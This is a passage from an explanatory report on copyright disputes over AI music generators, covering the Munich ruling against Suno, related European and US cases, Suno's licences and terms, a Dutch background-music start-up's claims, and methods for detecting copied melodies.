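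The ruling also addresses the form a reservation of rights must take. GEMA, like BumaStemra, had published its reservation in prose on its website, and Suno objected that this was not machine-readable and was not placed with the songs. The court instead found reservations on YouTube: a ban on crawlers in its robots.txt file, a ban on scraping in its terms of use, and the cipher itself. Suno had argued that YouTube, as a mere licensee, could not reserve rights in other people's music. If an appeal court agrees with the Munich judges on this, songwriters can benefit from YouTube's restrictions even though they have no control over its website.

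Suno told the court that it had downloaded the six songs only from YouTube, between the start of 2023 and mid-2024. According to PPC Land, the judges expected Suno to show where it had obtained each work and whether restrictions applied there. This is a step towards the reversed burden of proof that Etienne Valk had hoped for, but Suno had already admitted using these six songs. Without such an admission, a society would still have to prove first that Suno had used its members' songs.

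Suno also argued that a company meets the demands of copyright law by publishing the summary of its training content that the EU's AI Act requires. The court disagreed. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains that the court regarded the Act's transparency duties as a way to help rights holders enforce copyright, but not to replace it.

### Why a German court applied American law

GEMA also wanted a ruling on the copying in the United States. A German court would not normally hear a claim about what an American company did there, but the judges found their authority in the German law on collecting societies. It allows a society to sue where an infringement took place and, if the same infringer has committed several in different places, to bring all the claims before one of the competent courts. Lawmakers in the 1960s gave the example of a travelling event organiser who plays music without a licence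 in one town after another.

Suno objected that this rule allocates cases between German courts and does not extend to events entirely abroad. The judges replied that German rules on which local court may hear a case generally also determine whether German courts may hear it at all (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). They saw no conflict with international law, because a country may judge conduct abroad to which it has a real connection, though it needs the other country's consent to enforce its judgments there. This part of the ruling seems especially open to challenge, since it applies a rule about a travelling organiser to conduct overseas. Only collecting societies can use the rule, so a record label or an individual composer could not have brought the same claim.

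To decide which country's law applied, a separate question from jurisdiction, the court used the EU's Rome II Regulation. Under that regulation, a copyright claim falls under the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, even if that country is outside the EU. GEMA sought protection against copying in the United States, so American law applied. The judges researched that law themselves, partly in the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, and declined to consult an expert, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026).

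Suno's defence under American law was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. The Munich judges found against Suno on all four.

In assessing the purpose of the use, the judges asked whether Suno had transformed the songs into something new and concluded that it had produced recordings closely resembling them. They also saw the evasion of the rolling cipher as a sign of bad faith. On the nature of the work, they noted that the outputs reused the songs' creative elements, not just facts or ideas. They found that Suno had copied complete recordings and that these had not remained internal, because the outputs made the works accessible to the public. On market effect, they considered Suno's tracks a substitute for the originals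 and pointed to YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno.

Suno relied on two American rulings on books from 2025, Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta, in which judges had found that training was fair use. The Munich court distinguished both because no output in those cases closely reproduced a book. The judge in Bartz had said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. The Munich court therefore did not hold that training on copyrighted music is always unlawful in the United States, and its judges wrote that "not all models memorize their training data". GEMA's press statement *Court rules in favour of music creators* goes further, saying the court confirmed that American law requires AI providers to obtain licences from GEMA.

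American law forbids circumventing measures that control access to a work, and whether the cipher is such a measure is also open to argument. Suno maintained that it prevents copying, not access, because anyone can watch YouTube for free. The Munich judges classified it as an access control, but American courts will have to decide for themselves and may well disagree.

### Who is responsible for the outputs

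The court treated each near-copy that Suno produced as an infringement in its own right, even if it was an adaptation. It held Suno responsible rather than the people who typed the prompts, because a title, a style and the lyrics do not determine the notes. For the same reason, Suno could not claim the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's material.

The court rejected GEMA's claim based on the right of making available to the public. That right applies only if people can access a work at a time they choose, and the judges did not think this was true of a song that might take 176 attempts to generate. GEMA still won on the more general right of communication to the public, which the court found Suno had infringed both by offering the model and by delivering the outputs.

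The judges used the same figure when discussing market harm. Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, so they reasoned that even one near-copy per 176 prompts would have a significant effect. If every visitor had made one attempt, Suno would have produced about 12,600 near-copies that month. But the figure of 176 comes from prompts that contained the complete original lyrics, so the judges' reasoning holds only if ordinary users write such prompts too. GEMA said that many do, citing posts on forums and social media. Suno called this an abuse of the tool and said that filters now block protected lyrics. A few tutorials don't show how many users enter the lyrics of existing songs.

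Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, nevertheless considers the focus on outputs the clever part of GEMA's case. He told DW that it connects the use of music in training to the harm to the market when the model produces new tracks. That connection holds only for songs that a model demonstrably reproduces. GEMA's lawyers chose six hits, so we can infer little from the experiment about a lesser-known composer whose work Suno used only once.

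### What Suno has to do

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in its model in Germany, offering them there through such a model, and distributing the adaptations. For each breach it can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or, failing that, detention of up to six months. The judgment does not prevent Suno from operating in Germany or training on other music. The order refers to versions 3.5 and 4, so GEMA would probably have to show that a newer version contained the songs before a court would punish Suno over that version.

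Suno must also disclose how it used the works and how much it has earned from them since 1 July 2023, and it owes GEMA damages in an amount the court has yet to set. These two orders cover three songs and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", but not the Alphaville songs "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". The apparent reason is that Frank Mertens, who co-wrote both, had not signed the supplementary agreement in which the other writers confirmed that GEMA could act for them on AI. His co-writers could demand that Suno stop, but GEMA did not ask for money for these songs. A collecting society that wants damages may therefore need a signed agreement from every co-writer first.

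GEMA can enforce the four bans without waiting for an appeal if it provides €150,000 in security for each. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may also publish the court's orders in a quarter-page notice in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense.

In a statement that iMusician published, Suno said it had trained its models "to create new songs, not reproduce existing ones". It said the ruling mischaracterised its technology and American law, and that it was considering an appeal. No outlet appears to have reported whether Suno appealed.

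GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, told DW that he wanted to negotiate a licence, not to "clear Suno from the face of the earth". Under the model GEMA proposed in 2024, an AI company would pay 30% of its net income, with a minimum fee per generated track. Anyone who used the tracks commercially would pay the same rates as for music by people. If that model were accepted, a German gym that switched to AI background music would presumably save nothing on licence fees.

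### The rulings from Hamburg and London

In September 2024, two months before GEMA sued OpenAI, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke in a case about training data. He had sued LAION, a non-profit association that compiled a free dataset of more than five billion pairs of images and descriptions. LAION's software had to download each image to check that it matched its description. The court allowed the downloads under a separate exception for scientific research.

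The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg upheld the result on 10 December 2025 and added that the general text and data mining exception also applied. It read the exception broadly, treating the comparison of an image with its description as extracting information, and refused to narrow it for AI because lawmakers had intended it to cover AI. Kneschke's reservation of rights failed because it was written in ordinary language in a website's terms, and he could not show that any software available in 2021 would have recognised it. The case is now before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

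The Munich and Hamburg courts considered different copies, so Henneberg is only partly right that they reached opposite conclusions about the same provision. In the Hamburg case, LAION copied images to analyse them and did not build a model. The Munich court considered songs that remained in a finished model and could be reproduced in its output. In the OpenAI case, the Munich judges accepted that the exception can cover collecting training data, which is compatible with the Hamburg ruling.

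In the Suno case the judges went further, writing that if developers cannot currently prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Taken literally, that would make the exception useless for most generative AI, and it is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg court's view that lawmakers wanted the exception to apply to AI. The judges did not need to go that far. Suno made its training copies in the United States, so American law governed them and the German exception mattered only for the copies in the model.

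The courts also differ on what counts as a reservation of rights. The Hamburg judges required one that software of the time could read, whereas the Munich judges accepted a ban in YouTube's terms of use, alongside its robots.txt file and the cipher. This matters for BumaStemra because its reservation is written in ordinary language, like Kneschke's, but is more recent, and software had become far better at reading such language by then.

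The Munich ruling against OpenAI conflicts more sharply with a ruling in London. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Because the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom, Getty argued, among other things, that the model itself was an infringing copy. On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court found that Stable Diffusion's parameters do not store copies of the training images. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says that the Munich court "directly contradicted" this finding.

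The two courts had different evidence, and their factual findings could both be right. A model can learn what a beach looks like from thousands of photographs without retaining any of them, and the Munich court accepted that some models do not memorise their training data. The courts disagree about what it takes for a model to contain a copy. The London court looked at what the parameters hold and found that they hold no images. The Munich court inferred from the outputs that the songs must be in the model in some form. An English court shown that a model had produced "Mambo No. 5" after four prompts would have to decide whether it could still find that the model stored no copy.

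| Court and date | What it examined | Is there a copy in the model? | Does the mining exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 4 November 2025 | Stable Diffusion's parameters | No | Not at issue |
| Munich, 11 November 2025 | Lyrics in OpenAI's models | Yes | Possibly to collecting texts, but not to memorised lyrics |
| Hamburg, 10 December 2025 | Images copied to build a dataset | Not at issue | Yes |
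| Munich, 31 July 2026 | Music in Suno's models | Yes | No |

### The case before the EU Court of Justice

Suno had asked the Munich judges to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, which could settle these questions for both Germany and the Netherlands. The judges refused because they thought that existing case law on copying and communication to the public was clear enough, and that Suno's conduct was so plainly outside the mining exception that they did not need the EU court to interpret it.

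The Court has one case on generative AI, Like Company v Google. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini and of reproducing those articles in Gemini's answers. A court near Budapest submitted four questions to the Court, two about training and two about the answers.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on these articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). An advocate general is an independent adviser whose opinion the judges often follow but do not have to. In addition, the special right that EU law gives press publishers covers only the online use of their articles, which does not include training, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del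 Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

He was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. Gemini fetches news articles from the web while it writes an answer, and he thinks this can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) therefore treated the opinion as a defeat for the company. But a song generator that works from its training alone does not fetch anything, so this part of the opinion has little bearing on Suno.

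Szpunar still discussed training at length in case the judges wanted to consider it. He thinks it involves reproducing protected works, and he appears to think the mining exception can apply. International copyright law allows such exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the rights holder, and he sees no reason in that rule to read the mining exception more narrowly. That would bring him closer to Hamburg than to the broadest statements from Munich. But he warned that some of his views on training were provisional and that he might refine them in a later case.

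The Court has not ruled yet. If it follows his advice, it will decide Like Company v Google without saying whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

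## 2025 and 2026: record labels license Suno while others sue it

YourNeuroTune argues that deals between record labels and AI companies are settling the question of training. Since November 2025 Suno has reached agreements with Warner Music Group, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe. But Universal and Sony, the other two major record companies, are still suing Suno, as are the Danish and Canadian collecting societies and several owners of song rights.

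### What Warner licensed

Warner, Universal and Sony sued Suno in June 2024, and Warner settled in November 2025. In *A new chapter in music creation*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2025), announced that the company would build a new generation of models on licensed music. Warner's artists could also earn money by choosing to let Suno's users make music with their names, voices and compositions. Suno was still developing these artist features in September 2026, so the training licence is what matters for background music.

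Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and retired all its older ones the same day. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says the company trained v6 from scratch on different data than before. Warner chose which music to provide, and Suno used nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno says it also used data on its users' preferences, such as which of the two versions of each song they like better, but not audio they uploaded. It has since begun adding music from BMG and from participating artists at Believe.

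Universal and Sony allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026) in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. The preference data could be one such route, because users of the old models were choosing between tracks that owed their quality to unlicensed recordings. Suno's terms also allow a more direct route, using the tracks people generate to improve its models, but whether Suno did so is unknown.

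Even if Suno had permission for all the music it used to train v6, the licence does not cover tracks made with the retired models. Suno's users keep those tracks, so a company that built its catalogue with Suno before 9 September 2026 is selling music from models that Suno trained without permission. Warner has settled its claims over those models, and BMG's agreement settles Suno's earlier use of its recordings and songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*. Other rightsholders' claims are still open.

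It is also unclear how much of the money will reach musicians. Suno shares part of its revenue with its partners, who decide how to distribute it, but Brody would not disclose the terms to Axios, according to its article *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). The American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Dutch musicians have reason to read their contracts closely, because in three Dutch cases from 2025 the court held musicians to the contracts they had signed. The musicians wanted Universal to pay them at least 50% of its digital income instead of 20%, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates series part 2*.

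### Download limits and Udio's closed platform

Warner's agreement also called for monthly download caps for paying users, according to the press release quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. The caps took effect on 3 September 2026 and apply to old songs as well as new ones. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, Pro subscribers can download 20 songs a month and Premier subscribers 60, and both can buy more. Free users get seven downloads in total, for personal use only.

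The two paid plans, at $8 and $24 a month, both work out at 40 cents per downloaded song. That is far more than the 1.2 cents it costs a Premier subscriber to generate one, but still very little for a business. A gym open twelve hours a day needs 240 three-minute tracks to avoid repeating any that day. One Premier subscription would supply them in four months, for $96.

Suno introduced the caps to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. But Premier subscribers who work in Suno Studio, the company's editing suite, can download without limit, so the caps would only slightly hinder a determined supplier of background music.

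Udio, Suno's main rival, settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner a month later, and has since signed with Merlin, which represents independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt. Udio now runs what the industry calls a walled garden. Users cannot download their tracks or distribute them elsewhere, so a company could not sell them to gyms.

Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". This position is presumably why Universal licensed Udio but is still suing Suno, according to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026). If so, the largest record company has agreed to AI music only on terms that would rule out YourNeuroTune's business. Sony has not settled with Suno or Udio.

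### Why a label's licence does not cover the song

If a Warner artist records a song by a BumaStemra member who has no contract with Warner, Warner can license the recording for training but not the composition, which it doesn't own.

Large music companies often own publishers too. BMG's deal covers its publishing repertoire as well as its recordings, but only for artists and songwriters who choose to take part. Warner's agreement with Udio also covers both recordings and publishing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). But many songs have several writers with different publishers, and one publisher can generally license only its own share.

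Membership of a collecting society is another obstacle, because once a songwriter has transferred rights to a society, neither she nor her publisher can license them. Her contract determines which rights she has transferred. Older contracts may not mention AI, which is why GEMA had supplementary agreements in the Suno case.

Suno named Warner, BMG and Believe as its partners for v6, none of which is a collecting society. GEMA and its Danish and Canadian counterparts have gone to court instead, and BumaStemra said in January 2026 that it was still working on a licence for training. Suno may have trained even v6 on unlicensed compositions, unless Warner supplied only songs whose writers or collecting societies had also agreed.

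### What Suno's terms allow and promise

The terms in force since 3 September 2026 still assign Suno's rights in a track to the paying subscriber, but Suno does not promise "that any copyright will vest in any Output". Subscribers may use songs they download on a paid plan commercially, according to Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). They must get the files through Suno's download button, since the terms forbid recording a track as it plays. Suno said in a statement quoted in Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership* that subscribing later does not give a user commercial rights in songs made on the free plan.

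Selling a music subscription to a gym is commercial use, which Suno's terms allow, but it may breach a clause that forbids customers to use their tracks to compete with Suno, "including to create a competing product or service". *Prohibition on Competing Use of Outputs*, from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes this wording from the spring 2026 version. Its summary of the September version describes a similar ban.

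The clause does not mention music catalogues. Suno mainly sells access to a song generator, so a company that supplies playlists to gyms is not obviously a competitor. However, Suno also streams its own playlists of AI-generated tracks and could argue that a streaming catalogue competes with them. It seems more natural to read the clause as not covering such a supplier, but a careful supplier would ask Suno for written permission. BumaStemra could not enforce the clause because it is not a party to the contract.

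Suno promises customers very little protection if someone sues them over a track. ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* quotes a clause limiting Suno's total liability to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. For a Premier subscriber, the limit is $144. Suno also excludes liability for lost profits and requires private arbitration of disputes. If the limit is enforceable, a supplier that had to withdraw its whole catalogue after a court order would bear almost all of the loss itself.

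Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Suno considers anything its users generate "an original creation". That opinion doesn't bind rights holders who have no deal with Suno. The company is more cautious in its terms, where it warns that rights holders may be entitled to collect revenue when users distribute tracks on other companies' platforms. The warning is probably about services like Spotify, not gyms, but it doesn't support a promise that the music is free of fees.

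### The societies and publishers in court

| Claimant | Court | Filed | Claim concerns | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony | Federal court, Massachusetts | June 2024 | 560 recordings | Motions for judgment due 22 June 2027 |
| Koda | Copenhagen City Court | 4 November 2025 | Compositions | No ruling reported |
| Round Hill | Federal court, Northern California | 17 August 2026 | Compositions | No ruling reported |
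| SOCAN | Federal Court of Canada | 2 September 2026 | Compositions | No ruling reported |
| Universal and Sony | Federal court, Massachusetts | 18 September 2026 | 60,202 recordings | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October 2026 |

Koda, the Danish society for songwriters and publishers, has sued Suno in the case most similar to the one BumaStemra might bring. Koda wants the court to declare that Suno acted illegally by training on Koda members' music and by making that music available to the public, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued again, as Danish CMO Koda accuses company of stealing*. Koda also accuses Suno of ripping audio from YouTube and scraping lyrics from the internet.

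Like GEMA, Koda has published Suno tracks that closely resemble its members' songs. Complete Music Update's *"Innovation can't be built on stolen goods" says Koda CEO* (2025) describes the examples, which include Aqua's "Barbie Girl" and Junior Senior's "Move Your Feet", as almost identical to the originals. Like GEMA's examples, these are famous hits, but the Danish court will apply the same EU copyright directive that binds Dutch judges. A second European ruling against Suno would also make the Munich ruling look less like an outlier.

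SOCAN, the Canadian society, has a narrower claim. It argues that Suno infringes the right to perform songs in public by generating and streaming copies of them (BNN Bloomberg, *SOCAN sues Suno, alleges AI company copies Canadian music without paying creators*, 2026). It says it has found hundreds of outputs with substantial similarities to songs in its repertoire, including Nickelback's "Photograph". The claim avoids the question of where Suno trained its models, because the streaming reaches listeners in Canada. But SOCAN has to show a resemblance for each song, and a generic piano track for a hotel lobby may not resemble any particular song.

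Round Hill, an American investor in music rights, is suing Suno over the training itself. Its works include "Iris" by the Goo Goo Dolls and "Total Eclipse of the Heart". It accuses Suno of bypassing technical protection to copy songs onto its servers, and it is also suing Bright Data, a scraping company that allegedly supplied the tools. Round Hill says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion, close to the $1.1 billion value of its entire portfolio reported in Music Week's *Round Hill Music sues Suno and Anthropic in the US*. The figure is best read as a starting point for negotiation, although Round Hill says it does not intend to settle.

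In November 2026, groups that own the rights to music by Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued Suno, according to *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026).

### Universal and Sony's 60,000 recordings

The labels' original suit named only 560 recordings, as examples, because Suno would not say what it had trained on. The labels later gained access to Suno's training data through the court process and say they identified tens of thousands more recordings in it. In August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused to add 61,026 works to the case and suggested a separate suit. The labels filed one a month later over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

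The labels listed these recordings in an exhibit to their complaint. BumaStemra could in principle search the list for recordings of its members' songs. A match would be much better evidence than inferring from the size of the training set that it must include some Dutch songs.

The labels are seeking up to $150,000 per work in the first case, or $84 million in total. At the same rate, damages in the second case would be about $9 billion, well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June 2026. If Suno succeeds in arguing that any infringement was innocent, damages could fall to $200 per work, or about $12 million in the second case. The labels also want $2,500 for each time Suno bypassed YouTube's protection. Both sides have good reasons to settle because the possible outcomes vary so widely.

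No American court has yet ruled on whether Suno's training was fair use. Tech Times expected a ruling in the summer of 2026, but on 30 October Judge Saylor set 22 June 2027 as the deadline for motions that could decide the first case without a trial. Suno asked him the same day to pause the second case until he rules on those motions, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A decision before the second half of 2027 therefore seems unlikely.

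### Suno's defence

Suno's main argument is that copyright protects particular works, not the market for music in general. As in 2024, it defends its copying as a hidden step towards a tool that makes new songs. It calls this "quintessential fair use" in its answer of 1 September 2026, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*.

The argument is stronger in the labels' case than it was in Munich. GEMA showed the judges there near-copies of six songs. Suno points out in its answer that the American labels do not appear to allege that its outputs infringe their recordings. Their case is therefore closer to Bartz v Anthropic, in which Judge William Alsup called training on books "spectacularly" transformative, partly because the chatbot's answers did not resemble the books.

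The labels reply that Suno's tracks compete with the recordings it was trained on. They cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026, up from 28% in September 2025. Uploads are a poor measure of competition, since many of these tracks may have hardly any listeners. Background music is a better example for the labels, because a gym that switches to AI tracks stops playing the labels' recordings.

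But Suno can answer that losing customers to new songs is ordinary competition. A songwriter who grew up on Motown records and writes a hit in that style also takes listeners from Motown, and owes it nothing unless she copies a song. In Bartz, Alsup made a similar comparison to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Suno also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music. The judge in Kadrey v Meta was more open to the idea that large numbers of machine-made works could harm the market for the originals, although the plaintiffs lost for lack of evidence. Saylor will have to choose between these views, and the labels have had much more time to gather evidence than the Kadrey plaintiffs had.

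Suno's defence is weakest on how it obtained the music. Complete Music Update points out that Alsup did not extend fair use to material from illegal sources, which could matter for Suno's downloads from YouTube. Suno argues that the labels cannot sue over a breach of YouTube's technical protection because any breach would not have injured them. Its lawyers have called the claim "a gambit" to get around fair use. Even if Saylor rejected that claim, how Suno obtained the recordings could still count against fair use in the labels' ordinary copyright claims.

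Suno's licences could also affect the outcome. To argue market harm, the labels can cite the Warner and BMG deals as proof that companies will pay for training. Koda makes the same point about the Udio deal. Brody denies that the partnerships are "a deal about the data". He may well be right about the artist features, but his denial also suits Suno's position in court that it never needed a licence to train.

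Warner and BMG negotiated their deals while Suno faced the risk of enormous damages. If Saylor rules that Suno's training was fair use, the company will have much less reason to pay American rights holders for it when the current agreements expire. If he rules against Suno, Universal and Sony can demand far more than Warner did, perhaps including a walled garden like Udio's.

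## October 2026: what YourNeuroTune sells and how it checks its music

Most of what the public knows about YourNeuroTune comes from an interview its co-founder Sam Jansen gave Brouwers for the trade site IO+, and from related IO+ articles. These are friendly sources. According to *Offensys wins €50,000 at Brabant's AI Pitch Competition* (Brouwers, 2026), IO+ was profiling the finalists of the AI Pitch Competition, a start-up contest it helps to organise. YourNeuroTune did not finish in the top three at the final on 12 November, twelve days before BumaStemra's ultimatum.

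### From hardware players to an app

The company began by driving around the country with hardware music players and now runs an app. Venues sign themselves up and can play music within minutes, without an installer. Jansen says a gym in Riyadh uses the same software as a gym in Rotterdam. He told Brouwers (2026) for *Nine AI startups, one final* that the service operates in four countries and has more than 450 customers.

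If all 450 customers were Dutch venues that used to pay Buma's average fee, BumaStemra would lose about €184,000 a year. The real loss is probably lower, since some of them are abroad.

YourNeuroTune builds one catalogue per sector for all the venues in it, so each new track reaches them all immediately. Jansen described a catalogue for fitness, with "the next ones" for hospitality and retail. This suggests that only the fitness catalogue was finished in October, although Boles lists cafés, hotels and shops among the company's customers. Software schedules the tracks to suit each venue and the time of day. People with music production experience and professionals from the three sectors advise on what suits a venue.

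At Suno's current price of 40 cents per download, a thousand tracks cost $400, which is less than a dollar per customer when 450 customers share the catalogue. Most of YourNeuroTune's costs must therefore come from the software, selecting and checking tracks, and finding customers. Jansen calls awareness the main challenge, because most business owners have never questioned their music licence.

### What customers are promised

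The licensing promise has varied in strength. In September 2026, *From baggage holds to dementia care* (Brouwers, 2026) described a "royalty-free" catalogue aimed at "reducing or eliminating" licensing costs. A month later, Brouwers wrote that the music bypassed the collecting societies' repertoires. Jansen called the music a "legally clean alternative" in the English version of the interview. The Dutch version, *Functioneel, niet uit de hitlijsten* (Brouwers, 2026), uses "juridisch sluitend", which is closer to "legally watertight". Darroch quotes the term "rights-free music", and according to Nieuws.nl the company claims that customers no longer have to pay BumaStemra anything.

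Customers would expect a smaller bill if they heard "reducing", but might cancel the licence if they heard "watertight". Jansen seems to have known that the law could differ between countries, because IO+ reported in November that further growth would depend on legal due diligence in each market.

No outlet appears to have reported what YourNeuroTune charges. The 600 m² gym that pays BumaStemra and Sena about €1,551 a year would break even on a subscription of about €129 a month if it currently gets its music for free, for example from the radio. The suppliers in the 2018 Amsterdam case charged €45 to €90 a month, which would save the gym between €471 and €1,011 a year. A gym that already pays a supplier of ordinary business music would save more, since it could cancel that subscription too.

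Group classes could reduce the saving, because instructors may want songs their participants know. If an instructor plays even one chart hit in a dance workout, the gym again needs a licence for the class room, and BumaStemra's part alone costs €409 a year.

A venue that cancels its licences because of YourNeuroTune's promise could be liable for playing unlicensed music, as could one that relies on a consumer Spotify account. Boles thinks that if a court sided with BumaStemra, venues would bear the risk as well as the seller.

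### The company's safeguards

Jansen told Brouwers that YourNeuroTune is open with clients about its music being AI-generated and never presents it as the work of human artists. He said clients "know exactly what they are buying", but did not say that guests in a café would be told.

The company also says it does not clone the voices of real artists. The main benefit of this may be under privacy law rather than copyright. Etienne Valk told EenVandaag that a person's voice is personal data, so imitating it in a song can sometimes violate European privacy law. YourNeuroTune's promise not to generate music "in the style of" named artists goes further than copyright requires, because anyone may use a style. But if BumaStemra is right that the company uses Suno, the company gives up little by making this promise, because Suno already refuses prompts that name an artist.

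Someone reviews every track for quality and for lyrics unsuitable for public spaces, and the company discards those that fail. As Jansen describes it, this review doesn't check whether the lyrics come from an existing song. This matters because BumaStemra's repertoire includes lyrics, and GEMA won its case against OpenAI over lyrics alone. YourNeuroTune may well compare its lyrics with a database of existing ones, since that is far easier than comparing melodies, but Jansen mentions only audio and melody.

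The safeguard most relevant to the dispute is Jansen's statement that YourNeuroTune works "only with models under commercial licence". Jansen had just argued that the labels' settlements with AI companies were creating a framework that compensates rights holders. "Under commercial licence" could mean that the models' developers had licences for the music they trained on. It could also mean that YourNeuroTune has a subscription that permits commercial use, as any paying Suno customer does, regardless of how the model was trained.

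On the first reading, the claim would be hard to defend for anything made with Suno's retired models. Suno has no known licence from BumaStemra even for tracks made with v6. On the second reading, the claim could be true without addressing BumaStemra's complaint.

Jansen was more careful about the tracks themselves, saying that generating a new track "does not automatically establish its originality". YourNeuroTune therefore compares each track with what he calls a large catalogue of existing protected works before adding it to the service. Its software looks for similarities in audio and melody and flags possible overlaps for further evaluation. Jansen calls the technology the company's own and has not explained how it works, but the standard methods for such comparisons are well known.

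### Audio fingerprints

Apps that identify a song playing in a bar use fingerprinting. Wang (2003), a co-founder of the song recognition company Shazam, described the method in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*. The software makes a spectrogram, which shows how loud each frequency is at each moment, then keeps only the peaks and pairs them. If a peak at 440 Hz comes half a second before one at 660 Hz, the software stores the pair as (440, 660, 0.5), along with the song's name and the time at which the pair occurs.

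To check a new track, the software makes pairs in the same way and looks them up. A few will match some song by accident, at scattered times. But if dozens match one song, all shifted by the same number of seconds, the track almost certainly contains that recording.

The method works well in noisy conditions. In Wang's test on a library of 10,000 songs, it recognised about half of all 15-second clips even when the noise was roughly eight times as powerful as the music.

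It works poorly on a new performance. If a musician plays the same tune two semitones higher, the pair becomes (494, 741, 0.5), which is not in the database. A change of tempo alters the third number. Wang reported that his software could tell apart performances by the same artist that people can hardly distinguish. This helps to identify a recording, but finding a copied composition requires matching different performances of it.

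A song generator produces a new recording every time. Fingerprinting can detect a track that reproduces actual sounds from a training recording, which would matter mostly to labels and performers. The versions of "Mambo No. 5" that GEMA presented in Munich would probably have passed a fingerprinting check because they were new recordings.

### Melodies as sequences of intervals

To find a copied composition, software has to compare the notes. It first estimates the melody from the audio and numbers the notes in semitones, with middle C as 60. Then it subtracts each note's number from the next to get the intervals, which stay the same when the whole tune moves up or down in pitch.

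Take an invented melody of eight notes, C–E–G–F–E–D–G–C. A copy five semitones higher shares none of its note numbers, position by position, but all of its intervals:

| Melody | Notes | Intervals | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 64 67 65 64 62 67 60 | +4 +3 −2 −1 −2 +5 −7 | |
| Transposed copy | 65 69 72 70 69 67 72 65 | +4 +3 −2 −1 −2 +5 −7 | 100% |
| Transposed, one note changed | 65 69 72 70 70 67 72 65 | +4 +3 −2 0 −3 +5 −7 | 71% |
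| Different melody | 67 65 64 62 60 62 64 60 | −2 −1 −2 −2 +2 +2 −4 | 14% |

The last column uses edit distance, *d*, the smallest number of intervals one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. For sequences of *n* intervals, the similarity is

$$s = 1 - \frac{d}{n}$$

Changing one note in the third row altered two of the seven intervals, so the similarity is 1 − 2/7, or 71%. Turning the original into the melody in the last row takes six changes.

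A company using this method has to choose a threshold. The software would flag the copy with one changed note at 70% but miss it at 80%, although most listeners would recognise the tune. Simple edit distance also gives a shift of one semitone the same penalty as a leap of an octave, whereas the Munich judges did not think that a one-semitone change hid the original. A better program would penalise small changes less and also compare rhythm, for instance by using the ratio of each note's length to that of the note before.

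Lowering the threshold produces false alarms, because melodies share a lot of material. Even the last melody in the table shares the run −2 −1 −2 with the original, and that run is part of an ordinary descending scale.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem in a large catalogue. If every interval were one of five equally likely steps, a particular eight-note phrase would have a 1 in 78,125 chance of occurring at any given place. A catalogue of 100,000 songs with 300 notes each has about 29 million places to look, so the software would find about 375 exact matches by chance. For a twelve-note phrase, it would find 0.6 on average. Real melodies are more predictable than this, so the true numbers are higher. Short matches are therefore weak evidence of copying, but an eight-note hook can be the most recognisable part of a song.

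The software also has to identify the notes correctly. If it mistakes one note for the same note an octave higher, the intervals before and after it each change by twelve semitones. Pop vocals are relatively easy to follow, but background music includes many calm piano pieces with overlapping chords and electronic tracks with no lead instrument. These may have no single melody that the program can extract.

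### Comparing learned representations

A neural network can avoid the need to write down notes. It turns a stretch of audio into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers train it to give similar recordings similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

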